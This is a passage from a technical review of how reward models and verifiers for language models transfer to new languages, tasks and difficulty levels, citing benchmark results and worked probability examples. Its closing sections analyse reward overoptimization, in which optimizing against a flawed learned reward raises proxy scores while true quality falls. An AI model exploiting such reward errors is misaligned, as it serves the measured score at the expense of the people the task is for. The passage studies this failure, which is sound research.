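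The small loss suggests that the models had learned a standard the labellers shared. But OpenAI had recruited and instructed all the labellers for the same project, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the preferences of people with different values or needs. Experiments that move a reward model between public datasets do include different raters, as when Lin and colleagues switched between human and GPT-4 labels. But the prompts and answers usually changed too, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of the raters.

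### New languages

Preference data is scarce in most languages, so a reward model that worked across languages would be useful. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on comparisons in one language and used them to improve policies in another. They tried this on summarisation and open-ended dialogue, with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. People compared the resulting answers with those of the supervised policy, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

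Reward models borrowed from another language helped consistently, even without example answers in the target language for supervised fine-tuning. Surprisingly, they sometimes helped more than a reward model trained in the target language. One possible reason is that a reward model learns to give high scores to certain phrases as well as to good answers, and only a policy writing in the same language can use those phrases to raise its score.

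Ranking tests show a larger drop in performance. Razin, Lin and colleagues' explicit reward models, trained on just 2,000 comparisons, lost about ten points of accuracy on chat pairs in French or Spanish. The two results are compatible, because a reward model can lose that much accuracy and still pick better answers than a policy gives on its own.

### What improves transfer

More varied prompts help more than additional answers to the same prompts. Hou and colleagues showed this with verifiers trained on solutions to mathematics problems. They varied the size of the training set either by keeping all 11,000 problems and using 5 to 40 solutions for each, or by keeping 40 solutions per problem and using between an eighth of the problems and all of them. Both methods can produce training sets of the same size. For example, 11,000 problems with 5 solutions each and 1,375 problems with 40 solutions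 each both give 55,000 examples.

At every matched size, the verifier trained on more problems was better at picking solutions to 500 test problems, and its lead was larger when it chose among 64 solutions than among four. Training on many solutions to one problem may mostly teach the verifier what a right answer to that problem looks like. Swamy and colleagues saw little benefit from extra prompts in online training, but those prompts were unlabelled, while each of Hou and colleagues' problems came with new right/wrong labels. The training and test problems were all mathematics, so the experiment shows better transfer to new mathematics problems but doesn't test transfer to other subjects.

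Hou and colleagues also found that reward models trained on labels for each step of a mathematical solution were better at picking mathematical solutions than those trained on labels for the final answer. On programming and science questions, which had no step labels, the step-trained models were better in some cases and worse in others.

Another method changes how the reward model trains. A reward model's new output layer starts with random weights, and the early training steps can damage the representations underneath while that layer learns. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original layer that predicts the next token and train both layers at once:

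$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The first term is the usual loss on comparisons. In the simplest version, the second trains the network to give the winning answers a high probability, much like supervised fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The team trained Gemma 2B reward models on a mixture of public preference datasets, with and without the second term, then tested them on unseen pairs from the mixture and on two datasets outside it. These were HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which has human judgements of chat answers.

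| Training | Familiar pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 comparisons, usual loss | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 comparisons, with text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 comparisons, usual loss | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 comparisons, with text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

With the larger training set, the text loss added 1.1 points on familiar pairs and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment. On both unfamiliar collections, a reward model trained with the text loss on 40,000 comparisons beat one trained without it on 400,000. These gains are more informative than the scores, because some collections are easier than others. The text-trained models scored higher on HHH-Alignment than on the data they had trained on, but that isn't evidence that they judge unfamiliar pairs better.

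Yang, Ding and colleagues also froze the pre-trained network and trained only the new output layers, which tests how much pretraining contributes by itself. With 400,000 comparisons, the frozen model correctly ranked 63.8% of pairs similar to its training data, eight points below ordinary training. On MT-Bench it ranked 69.5% correctly, less than two points below ordinary training. Much of the ability to judge unfamiliar chat may therefore come from pretraining, although the frozen model trailed by seven points on HHH-Alignment.

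The method is close to that of Askell and colleagues, in which an imitation loss helped preference models transfer. In both cases the reward model judges unfamiliar answers better because it was also trained to generate text. That makes it hard to treat judging and generating as separate skills, only one of which transfers.

Small changes in training can determine whether a reward model trained on general feedback judges mathematics and code well. On the mathematics and code pairs in *RewardBench*, a Mistral 7B reward model trained on 40,000 comparisons scored 58% with the usual loss and 82% with one version of the text loss. But label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence, also raised the score from 58% to 80%, and adding a margin to the usual loss lowered it to 44%.

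### Current reward models

The newer benchmarks are harder, partly because their designers try to remove the shortcuts. On *RewardBench 2*, where random guessing scores 25%, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained in 2026 averaged 57%. It scored 78% on safety but only 37% on following precise instructions.

*RMGAP*, by Yangyang Zhou and Yi-Chen Li, uses 1,097 tasks to test whether a reward model can adjust its standard to what the user asks for. For each task, language models write four answers that differ in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. They also write four requests, each best met by a different answer, and each request comes in three wordings. In one example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a user who wants precise wording, while a chatty explanation suits a community safety workshop for teenagers.

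Under this design, a reward model that applied one fixed standard of quality would always put the same answer first. Each answer is right for one request in four, so the model would score 25%, the same as guessing, and rank exactly 50% of pairs correctly. The best result among the 24 configurations tested was 49.27%, from Qwen3-235B, a large language model prompted to rank the answers. The best trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 49.16% with 8 billion parameters and ranked 70% of pairs correctly.

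Zhou and Li also measured how often a model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings of a request. Random rankings would match once in 576 tries, because four answers can be ordered in 24 ways. The small trained Skywork model kept the same order 58% of the time and the prompted Qwen3 model only 16%. A model that ignored the request would be perfectly consistent, so consistency alone isn't evidence of good judgement. Together with the accuracy scores, though, it suggests that the Skywork model's choices depended less on wording. Language models wrote the requests and answers, so the results may not hold for what real users write.

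In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) test reward models on the cases where the models disagree most. They took 1,000 prompts from existing benchmarks, rewrote them to make it less likely that the reward models had seen them, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored every answer. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, the team selected the ten answer pairs on which the two models' preferences differed most, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answer in each pair was better.

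When two reward models prefer different answers, one of them has to be right, so the average score in this competition is close to 50% however good or bad the models are. The ten scores average 49.9%, ranging from 91.6% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B down to 24.9%. The lowest-scoring model was usually wrong when it strongly disagreed with another, but it could still do better than guessing on ordinary prompts.

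Four of the ten reward models also appear in *RMGAP*, and the two tests order them very differently.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly on *RMGAP* | Agreement with the judge on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% | 24.9% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 44.1% |

The two newer Skywork models lead on *RMGAP* and come last on the disputed pairs. Length may be part of the reason. Luo and colleagues found that some reward models preferred short answers where the judge wanted a fuller one, for instance to the question of what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. *RMGAP* often asks for a terse answer, so a preference for brevity would lower scores less there. The judge agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 pairs, so its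 preferences don't seem unusual. The reversal could partly be chance, since the two tests share only four models, but it is a good reason not to treat either score as a general measure of transfer.

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter reward model on 4,500 disputed pairs, which raised its *RewardBench 2* score from 56.8% to 59.9%. It improved in mathematics but got worse in safety and in judging whether an answer stays on topic. They didn't compare this with fine-tuning on 4,500 randomly chosen pairs, so the improvement may come simply from having more data.

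The newest of these tests is in *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which trained generative reward models on 74,000 comparisons in mathematics, code and safety. These models write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. The paper's method first trains a specialist for each subject, then trains a single model to imitate all three, whereas the usual method trains one model on the mixed data with reinforcement learning.

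Starting from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the new method raised average accuracy on the three trained subjects of RM-Bench, another ranking benchmark, by 8.8 points, from 72.5% to 81.3%. On the benchmark's chat pairs, where guessing scores 50%, it raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 59.4% to 61.0%, while the usual method lowered it to 58.1%. On creative writing, the new method was more accurate than the usual one when the judge picked the best of several answers (52.3% against 47.0%), but less accurate when the judge compared two answers at a time (65.0% against 67.7%).

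Another experiment by Su and colleagues found uneven transfer between subjects. Training the same starting model only on mathematics comparisons raised its accuracy on *RewardBench* mathematics from 86.6% to 96.4% and on code from 86.8% to 91.6%, but lowered its accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%. Checking a proof and checking a program both involve looking for an error in a chain of steps, while judging safety means deciding whether to answer a request at all. The result supports the explanation suggested earlier for the conflict between Lin's and Razin's results, that a reward model transfers well where the standard of quality stays the same.

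### The missing policy

Most of these experiments don't compare the reward model with a policy trained on the same data. Clymer and colleagues chose reward models because they are easier to train and evaluate than generative models, and note that the results don't necessarily extend to generative models. A policy trained on the Python comparisons might also have improved on history questions, or might have been swayed by the same $100 offer.

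Papers that include a policy don't compare it with the reward model on equal terms. Stiennon and colleagues' supervised policy was a poor judge of summaries, but it had learned from example summaries, not from the comparisons used to train the reward model. On *RMGAP*, a reward model picked the best of four answers 39% of the time, against 31% for a DPO policy built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base, but Zhou and Li don't establish that the two trained on the same comparisons.

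Stiennon and colleagues also had people rate news summaries written by a policy trained with the reward model on Reddit posts alone. The ratings were almost as high as those of an equally large model fine-tuned on news summaries. The policy transferred well, but its score on a seven-point quality scale can't be compared with the reward model's 66.5% ranking accuracy. The result also doesn't show whether the policy's success on news came from the reward model or from summarising ability it already had.

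A fairer comparison would be relatively easy to run. Clymer and colleagues' training sets consist of pairs of better and worse responses, so researchers could train a policy on the same pairs with DPO and use its implicit reward to rank the same test pairs. That would show whether policies also learn the familiar persona instead of the instruction, and whether they do so more or less often than reward models.

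## Does picking answers with a learned verifier beat training the generator further?

Most of the transfer tests described so far did not include the policy. Mathematics allows a closer comparison, because a problem with a known answer can be used to train either the generator or a verifier. A developer can fine-tune the generator on a worked solution, or can have it attempt the problem many times, label each attempt right or wrong from the answer key, and train a verifier on the labels. At test time the generator stays fixed and the verifier picks among its attempts, so any gain over a single attempt comes only from sampling and picking.

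### Grade-school problems

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using GPT-3 models of 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They had people write about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, called GSM8K, and used 7,500 of them for training. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and the model has to find how many each of 16 people gets.

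As a baseline, they fine-tuned a model on the written solutions for 20 passes through the data and took one answer to each test problem. For the verifier method, they fine-tuned a generator for only two passes, sampled 100 solutions to every training problem, and labelled a solution right if it ended in the correct number. They trained a verifier of the same size on those labels. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one.

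The generator's training was stopped early because more passes made its samples too alike. Its accuracy on a single try kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few passes and then fell. Longer training can therefore make a generator work less well with a verifier.

With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter generator and its verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that adding the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. They also estimated by naive extrapolation that fine-tuning alone would need a model with $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems. These models are long out of date, but the comparison became the standard argument for verifiers.

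With small training sets, the verifier didn't help. Cobbe and colleagues think it learned to recognise the correct answers to particular problems before it learned what correct reasoning looks like. The larger verifier needed fewer problems than the smaller one to beat fine-tuning. If verifiers worked mainly because a judge has a simpler rule to learn than a generator and so needs fewer examples, their lead should have been largest when data was scarce. One possible reply to this objection is that 100 labelled solutions to one problem carry much less information than solutions to 100 problems, as Hou and colleagues later found.

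Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led them to suspect that verifiers often rely on coarse cues rather than checking the work. A verifier that predicted after every token whether the solution would turn out right ended up better than one that judged only the finished solution. Predicting success from a partial solution is harder, and according to the theory in the earlier section on why judging might carry over, the reward model's main advantage is that it avoids this task. Here, though, the harder task made the verifier less prone to memorising.

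Both methods used the same problems, but the verifier method also used a second network and 100 attempts per test problem, while the baseline had one attempt. Taking the most common of the 100 answers might have produced some of the gain without a verifier. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the experiment measures how well each method learns a task but provides little evidence about transfer.

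### Exams the verifier had not trained on

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, included the missing baseline and a test on unfamiliar material. They built one generator from the base version of GPT-4 and trained two verifiers to choose among its solutions. One learned from whole solutions that a program had labeled right or wrong using the answer key. The other learned from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each would score about 60%.

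A label on a whole solution can show that it contains an error but not where. Such a label adds little information on hard problems, where most attempts contain an error. Lightman and colleagues believe this is why the verifier trained on step labels did better than the one trained on whole-solution labels, even though the latter had over ten times as much training data. On 500 unseen problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, the step-trained verifier picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time.

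They then tested both verifiers on 234 questions from recent exams: AP exams, which American high-school students take for advanced courses, in three subjects, and the AMC mathematics competitions. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each question. Majority voting takes the most common final answer and uses no verifier.

| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | Verifier trained on whole solutions | Verifier trained on steps |
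|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The step-trained verifier beat voting on every exam, while the other verifier lost to voting on all three AP exams. So a verifier can do worse than voting on unfamiliar questions even when it does slightly better on familiar ones, as this one did on MATH. The step-trained verifier got 27 more questions right than voting did, 17 of them from the AMC competitions, the exams most like its training problems. In chemistry and physics, which were new subjects for it, it got seven more right out of 105. This is some evidence of transfer, but the sample is small.

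Lightman and colleagues' result is not evidence that the verifier transfers better than a generator. They fine-tuned their generator only to lay out solutions step by step, and never trained it further on the same problems for comparison.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a less encouraging result from Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found that reward models scoring each step typically fail to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. These models also did worse than critics, which are language models that assess a solution step by step in words.

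### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

In the experiment closest to the claim, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*) studied how people could supervise models on problems too hard for people to label. To simulate this, they treated MATH difficulty levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained generators and verifiers with solutions to easy problems only, then tested them on 500 problems from all five levels. Judging by the reported percentages, 262 of these were hard.

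The generators were Llemma mathematics models with 7 billion or 34 billion parameters. Their training solutions came from either PRM800K, the GPT-4 solutions from Lightman and colleagues' project, or MetaMath, a set written by ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues also trained generators on all five levels to see how much a generator loses by never training on hard problems. The table gives accuracy on the whole test.

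| Generator and training solutions | How it answered | Trained on all levels | Trained on levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34B, MetaMath | One answer | 35.4% | 32.2% |
| 34B, MetaMath | Majority of 256 | 45.6% | 43.4% |
| 34B, PRM800K | Majority of 256 | 46.4% | 46.0% |
| 7B, MetaMath | Majority of 256 | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| 7B, PRM800K | Majority of 256 | 36.2% | 36.0% |

The generators lost very little accuracy. The 2.2-point loss in the second row is 11 problems, and even if all of them were hard, accuracy on hard problems would have fallen by only about four points. The paper also reports the 7B generator's single-answer accuracy on the hard problems alone. It was slightly higher after training on easy problems than after training on all levels, at 12.2% versus 9.9% with PRM800K solutions and 14.9% versus 13.7% with MetaMath solutions.

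When Sun and colleagues added the verifiers, plain best-of-n did about as well as majority voting. Weighted voting, in which each solution votes for its final answer and the verifier's score sets the weight of the vote, worked better. In one test problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre, and the task is to find the length of a hallway it crosses in 90 seconds. Of the sampled solutions, 139 gave 36 metres and 99 gave the correct 10 metres. The verifier's scores added up to 11.3 for the wrong answer and 23.7 for the right one, so weighted voting chose the correct answer where majority voting did not.

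With 1,024 samples and a verifier trained on easy problems, the 34B model reached 52.5% on the whole test. No 34B generator, including those trained on hard problems, exceeded 46.4% by majority voting with 256 samples. For this model, picking answers with the verifier gave higher accuracy than training the generator on the hard levels, although the larger number of samples may account for some of the difference.

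Sun and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that verifiers generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do, because weighted voting beat majority voting by a larger margin on the hard problems than on the easy ones. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a verifier has more room to help on hard problems even if it judges answers to them less accurately.

Suppose that on an easy problem 60% of the samples give the right answer and 20% give the most common wrong one. Majority voting already succeeds, so a verifier can't improve the result. On a hard problem, 30% give the right answer and 45% give the most common wrong one, so majority voting fails. Suppose also that the verifier's average score for right solutions is three times its average for wrong ones on easy problems, but only twice on hard ones. If votes are weighted by verifier score, the right answer to the hard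 problem gets $30 \times 2 = 60$ against 45 and wins. The whole gain comes from the hard problem, even though the verifier is worse there.

The re-ranking experiments show that a verifier trained only on easy problems was still useful on hard ones, which is the transfer link of the claim. They can't show that the verifier lost less than the generator from this training, because they don't compare it with a verifier trained on all levels. Sun and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for the generators, which lost between nothing and a few points, so the verifier could hardly have lost much less.

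The team found a similar pattern in programming. They trained 34B Code Llama models on the introductory problems in APPS, a set of coding questions, and tested them on introductory, interview and competition problems.

| Problems solved completely | Introductory (100) | Interview (300) | Competition (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all levels, one answer | 22.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Trained on introductory, one answer | 21.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
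| The same, verifier picks from 16 | 30.0% | 10.7% | 3.0% |
| The same, perfect picker | 44.0% | 18.3% | 8.0% |

Training the generator on the harder problems barely changed its results, while using the verifier to pick answers raised the share of interview questions solved from 6.0% to 10.7%. Perfect selection would have reached 18.3%, so the verifier often failed to pick a correct program that the generator had written. The competition results rest on one to eight problems, which is too few to support a conclusion.

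### Using the easy-trained verifier as a teacher

Sun and colleagues also used the verifier to train the 7B generator, which tests whether a policy inherits the verifier's ability on hard problems. Some runs sampled answers only to easy questions, while ten used hard questions. The verifier alone judged the hard-question answers in three of those ten runs, and the team used the answer key for them in the other seven. "DPO in rounds" is online DPO that samples and scores new answers before each round.

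| Further training of the 7B policy | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| **PRM800K solutions:** none | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| PPO on easy questions, answer key only | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| PPO on all questions, with verifier | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| PPO on all questions, answer key for all levels | 42.0% | 10.7% |
| **MetaMath solutions:** none | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO on easy questions, answer key only | 50.8% | 15.3% |
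| DPO in rounds on easy questions, with verifier | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| DPO in rounds on all questions, with verifier | 49.6% | 10.7% |
| PPO on all questions, with verifier | 53.8% | 16.0% |

Most of the improvement was on the easy levels. In the best PRM800K run, the policy solved 41 more easy problems than before and seven more hard ones. In the best MetaMath runs, it solved 23 more easy problems and three more hard ones.

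The paper's headline result is that a policy with human supervision only on easy problems reached 34.0% overall, ahead of the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. Two MetaMath runs reached 34.0%, but one of them used no hard questions. The verifier may have helped that policy by grading the steps of its easy solutions, which does not require transfer to hard problems. When the same method also used hard questions scored by the verifier, accuracy on hard problems fell from 16.0% to 10.7%, or 14 fewer problems solved.

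The verifier may not have caused that drop. On PRM800K, PPO also scored lower on hard problems when it trained with the true answers to hard questions (10.7%) than when it trained on easy questions alone (14.1%). Hard questions may be poor training material for a policy that rarely solves them. The team also chose when to stop each run by accuracy on validation problems from all five levels, so the hard problems had a small influence on training. Overall, the reinforcement-learning results are weak evidence that a policy inherits an advantage on harder problems from its judge.

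### Generators that move from easy to hard without a verifier

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied the same kind of shift with no verifier. They adapted language models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to easy questions, either by fine-tuning or by putting examples in the prompt, and tested them on hard ones. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that easy data recovers:

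$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

The three terms are accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and with no training data. If a model scores 40% with no training data, 55% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, easy data has recovered 75% of the improvement from hard data. Hase and colleagues usually found that easy data recovered between 70% and 100%, across four collections of questions and several ways of adapting the model. In one case, a model prompted with third-grade questions did almost as well on college questions as one prompted with college questions.

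Hase and colleagues argue that easy examples teach the model little new knowledge and instead bring out what it learned in pretraining, whether that knowledge is easy or hard. The same pretraining argument is made for reward models, so it gives no reason to expect reward models and generators to generalize differently. Easy data could be the better choice when hard questions are expensive to label or their labels contain more errors. However, they also found signs that transfer weakens when the gap in difficulty is large enough.

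Not all of these results apply to generation. Two of the four collections are multiple choice, and a third has yes-or-no questions. On these, a model that scores the listed options and returns the best one is doing something closer to judging. One of the methods was a linear classifier that takes the model's representation of a question with a candidate answer and outputs a score, much as an explicit reward model does. Only GSM8K, where easy problems had two or three steps and hard ones had six to eleven, requires the model to work out an answer with no options given.

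Sun and colleagues acknowledge that easy data is a strong baseline for multiple-choice questions, and they chose MATH as a harder test. But their generators also transferred well there. They decided against measuring the share recovered because some models trained on easy problems beat models trained on everything, which would put the share above 100%. Generators lost little on the shifts these two papers studied, which leaves little room to explain the gains from preference learning by generators losing much more than judges.

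### Why more samples stop helping

Search can improve on a generator's answers only as long as the verifier rarely prefers a wrong one. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400, then declined. They suggest that a large enough sample is likely to include a wrong solution that fools the verifier.

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose the generator solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and in another 0.2% it writes a wrong solution that the verifier scores above every right one. Best-of-n succeeds when at least one attempt is right and none is such a fooler:

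$$P(\text{success}) = 0.998^n - 0.948^n$$

With 10 samples, the method succeeds 39% of the time, and most failures happen because none of the samples is right. With 60 samples, it succeeds 85% of the time. With 1,000 samples, there are almost certainly many right answers, but there is also a fooler 86% of the time, and the success rate drops to 14%. The verifier is the same throughout, and it would rank almost every pair correctly in an ordinary test.

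Taking a majority vote among several high-scoring solutions reduces the risk of choosing a wrong one that fools the verifier, because it can't outvote several correct solutions that agree. Cobbe and colleagues got the best results with a vote among the top three to five of 100 solutions, or about the top 30 of 3,200. A better verifier also delays the point at which sampling more solutions lowers accuracy. Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and the lead of their step-trained verifier over majority voting widened as the number grew.

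Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a different procedure, in which the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer or the attempts run out. Their verifier was a programmed checker, the unit tests that come with the coding collections HumanEval and MBPP. They checked the accepted programs against much larger sets of tests. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

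More attempts can't raise the chance that an accepted answer to a given problem is right. Let $p$ be the generator's chance of being right, $a$ the share of right answers the verifier accepts and $b$ the share of wrong ones. Each attempt ends in acceptance with probability $s = pa + (1-p)b$, so the chance of having returned a wrong answer within $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,b}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^n\big)$$

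The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it doesn't depend on $n$. Across a mixture of problems, however, that share grows with $n$. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the generator is right 50% of the time on the easy ones and 1% of the time on the hard ones. On both kinds, the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
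|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% | 3.7% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 47.5% | 13.5% | 39.0% |
| 100 | 55.0% | 44.8% | 0.1% |

Going from five attempts to 100 adds 7.5 points of right answers and over 31 points of wrong ones. After five attempts, the verifier has accepted an answer to nearly all the easy problems, so the remaining attempts go mostly to hard ones. On those, the generator writes 99 wrong answers for every right one, and the verifier accepts 5.5 wrong answers for every right one. In this example, five attempts are best if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and two are best if it does four times as much harm.

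Stroebl and colleagues found the same thing with real models. They sampled 200 programs for each HumanEval task, counted one point for each correct program and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that passed the tests. When the penalty was four points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though the score ignored computation. For some model families, including Code Llama, false acceptances grew more slowly, and the best limit was much higher when the penalty was small. The researchers could not explain the difference.

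They also found that programs that pass are more often faulty when they come from weaker models. A weak model therefore can't catch up with a strong one by sampling if the strong model's first answer is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers. They suspect that weak models write fragile code because these models understand the tasks less well.

Part of the effect would appear even without that, because the share of accepted answers that are right depends on the generator as well as the verifier, as in the earlier acceptance-rate example. Improving the generator therefore raises the highest accuracy the same verifier can achieve, so further generator training and better verification complement each other.

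The unit tests in this experiment never rejected a correct program, and their errors stayed the same from one model to the next. But on unfamiliar prompts, a learned verifier may accept more wrong answers while the generator produces fewer right ones. Both changes lower the ceiling, so a number of samples that works on familiar problems may be too large on new ones.

### Combining weak verifiers

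If verifiers have different blind spots, several together may catch errors that one misses. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) based their method, Weaver, on this idea in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. They collected 33 verifiers of 7 to 72 billion parameters, some of them reward models and others language models prompted to judge answers. They define the "generation–verification gap" as the share of problems on which the generator writes a right answer but the verifier doesn't pick it.

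The verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points in how often they picked a right answer, and averaging their scores gives the bad ones as much influence as the good ones. Combining the scores with weights learned from plentiful labelled answers beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points. But with labels for only 1% of the data, the same approach lost about 20% in accuracy on average.

Weaver estimates each verifier's reliability mostly from how often the verifiers agree with one another. In a simplified version, each verifier votes right or wrong and is correct with probability $a_i$, whatever the truth. If their errors are independent, two verifiers agree with probability

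$$A_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2A_{ij}-1 = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$$

Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. The right-hand formula gives products of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Then $2a_1 - 1 = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.16 / 0.12} = 0.8$, so verifier 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for verifier 2 and 60% for verifier 3. It requires no labeled answers, but it does assume that the verifiers are better than chance.

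The best weight for the vote of a verifier with reliability $a$ is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, or about 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4 for the three verifiers. If verifiers 2 and 3 accept an answer that verifier 1 rejects, the plain majority accepts it, but the weighted vote rejects it by 2.2 to 1.8. The actual method also allows a verifier to be more reliable on right answers than on wrong ones, discards the worst verifiers, and uses a small labelled sample to estimate how often the generator is right.

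Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that, across reasoning and mathematics tasks, Weaver improved on the generator's first answer by 17.9% for models with 8 billion parameters and 14.5% for models with 70 billion. It beat majority voting by 13.5% and the plain average of the verifiers by 17.1%. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, it averaged 87.7%, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 69.0% for the earlier GPT-4o.

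The Weaver paper compares its method's gain with the improvement from GPT-4o to o3-mini, which took extensive further training. On those tasks, picking answers improved results about as much as training a better generator. The comparison doesn't hold the data constant, because the 33 verifiers had already been trained extensively. It also left out computation at first, although a single verifier of 400 million parameters, later trained to imitate the combination, kept 98.7% of its accuracy.

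This approach is appealing for transfer because it doesn't require every judge to cope with unfamiliar prompts. Weaver estimates reliability on the new task, so it can give little weight to a reward model that has stopped working there. Its weakness is that it assumes verifiers make independent errors. Language models learn from overlapping text and often favor similar answers, so several may accept the same plausible mistake. Two verifiers that share all their errors always agree, and the formula above treats that agreement as a sign of accuracy. Shared errors seem most likely on material that none of the verifiers trained on, where Weaver would be most useful.

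## When does a reward model fail where the policy does not?

A policy only needs to be right about the answers it tends to write. If it would give a certain bad answer once in 10,000 tries, users almost never see it. But a reward model under optimization has to accurately score every answer the optimizer can reach, because the optimizer makes any high-scoring answer more likely, even if the score is wrong.

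The same reward model error can have a small or large effect on the policy, depending on $\beta$. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then normalizes. Suppose the usual answers to a prompt all get a reward of 0, but the reward model mistakenly gives 3 to a bad answer that the reference model writes once in 10,000 tries. With $\beta$ at 1, the bad answer becomes about 20 times as likely, and the trained policy gives it 0.2% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.25, its weight grows by a factor of $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, and the policy gives it 94% of the time. A ranking test on pairs of the reference model's answers would almost never catch the error, since only about one pair in 5,000 contains the bad answer.

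The asymmetry comes from how developers use the two models, and it doesn't imply that policies learn more from the same data. A policy trained directly on comparisons can also favour strange answers. A failure is therefore evidence against the reward model only if the fine-tuned policy didn't have the same fault before optimization. The evidence is stronger if a policy trained with DPO on the same comparisons also avoids the fault.

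### True reward rises, peaks and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy moves toward higher learned reward. Human labels for every measurement would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, with best-of-n or PPO, and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

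The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance of the optimized policy from the starting one, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

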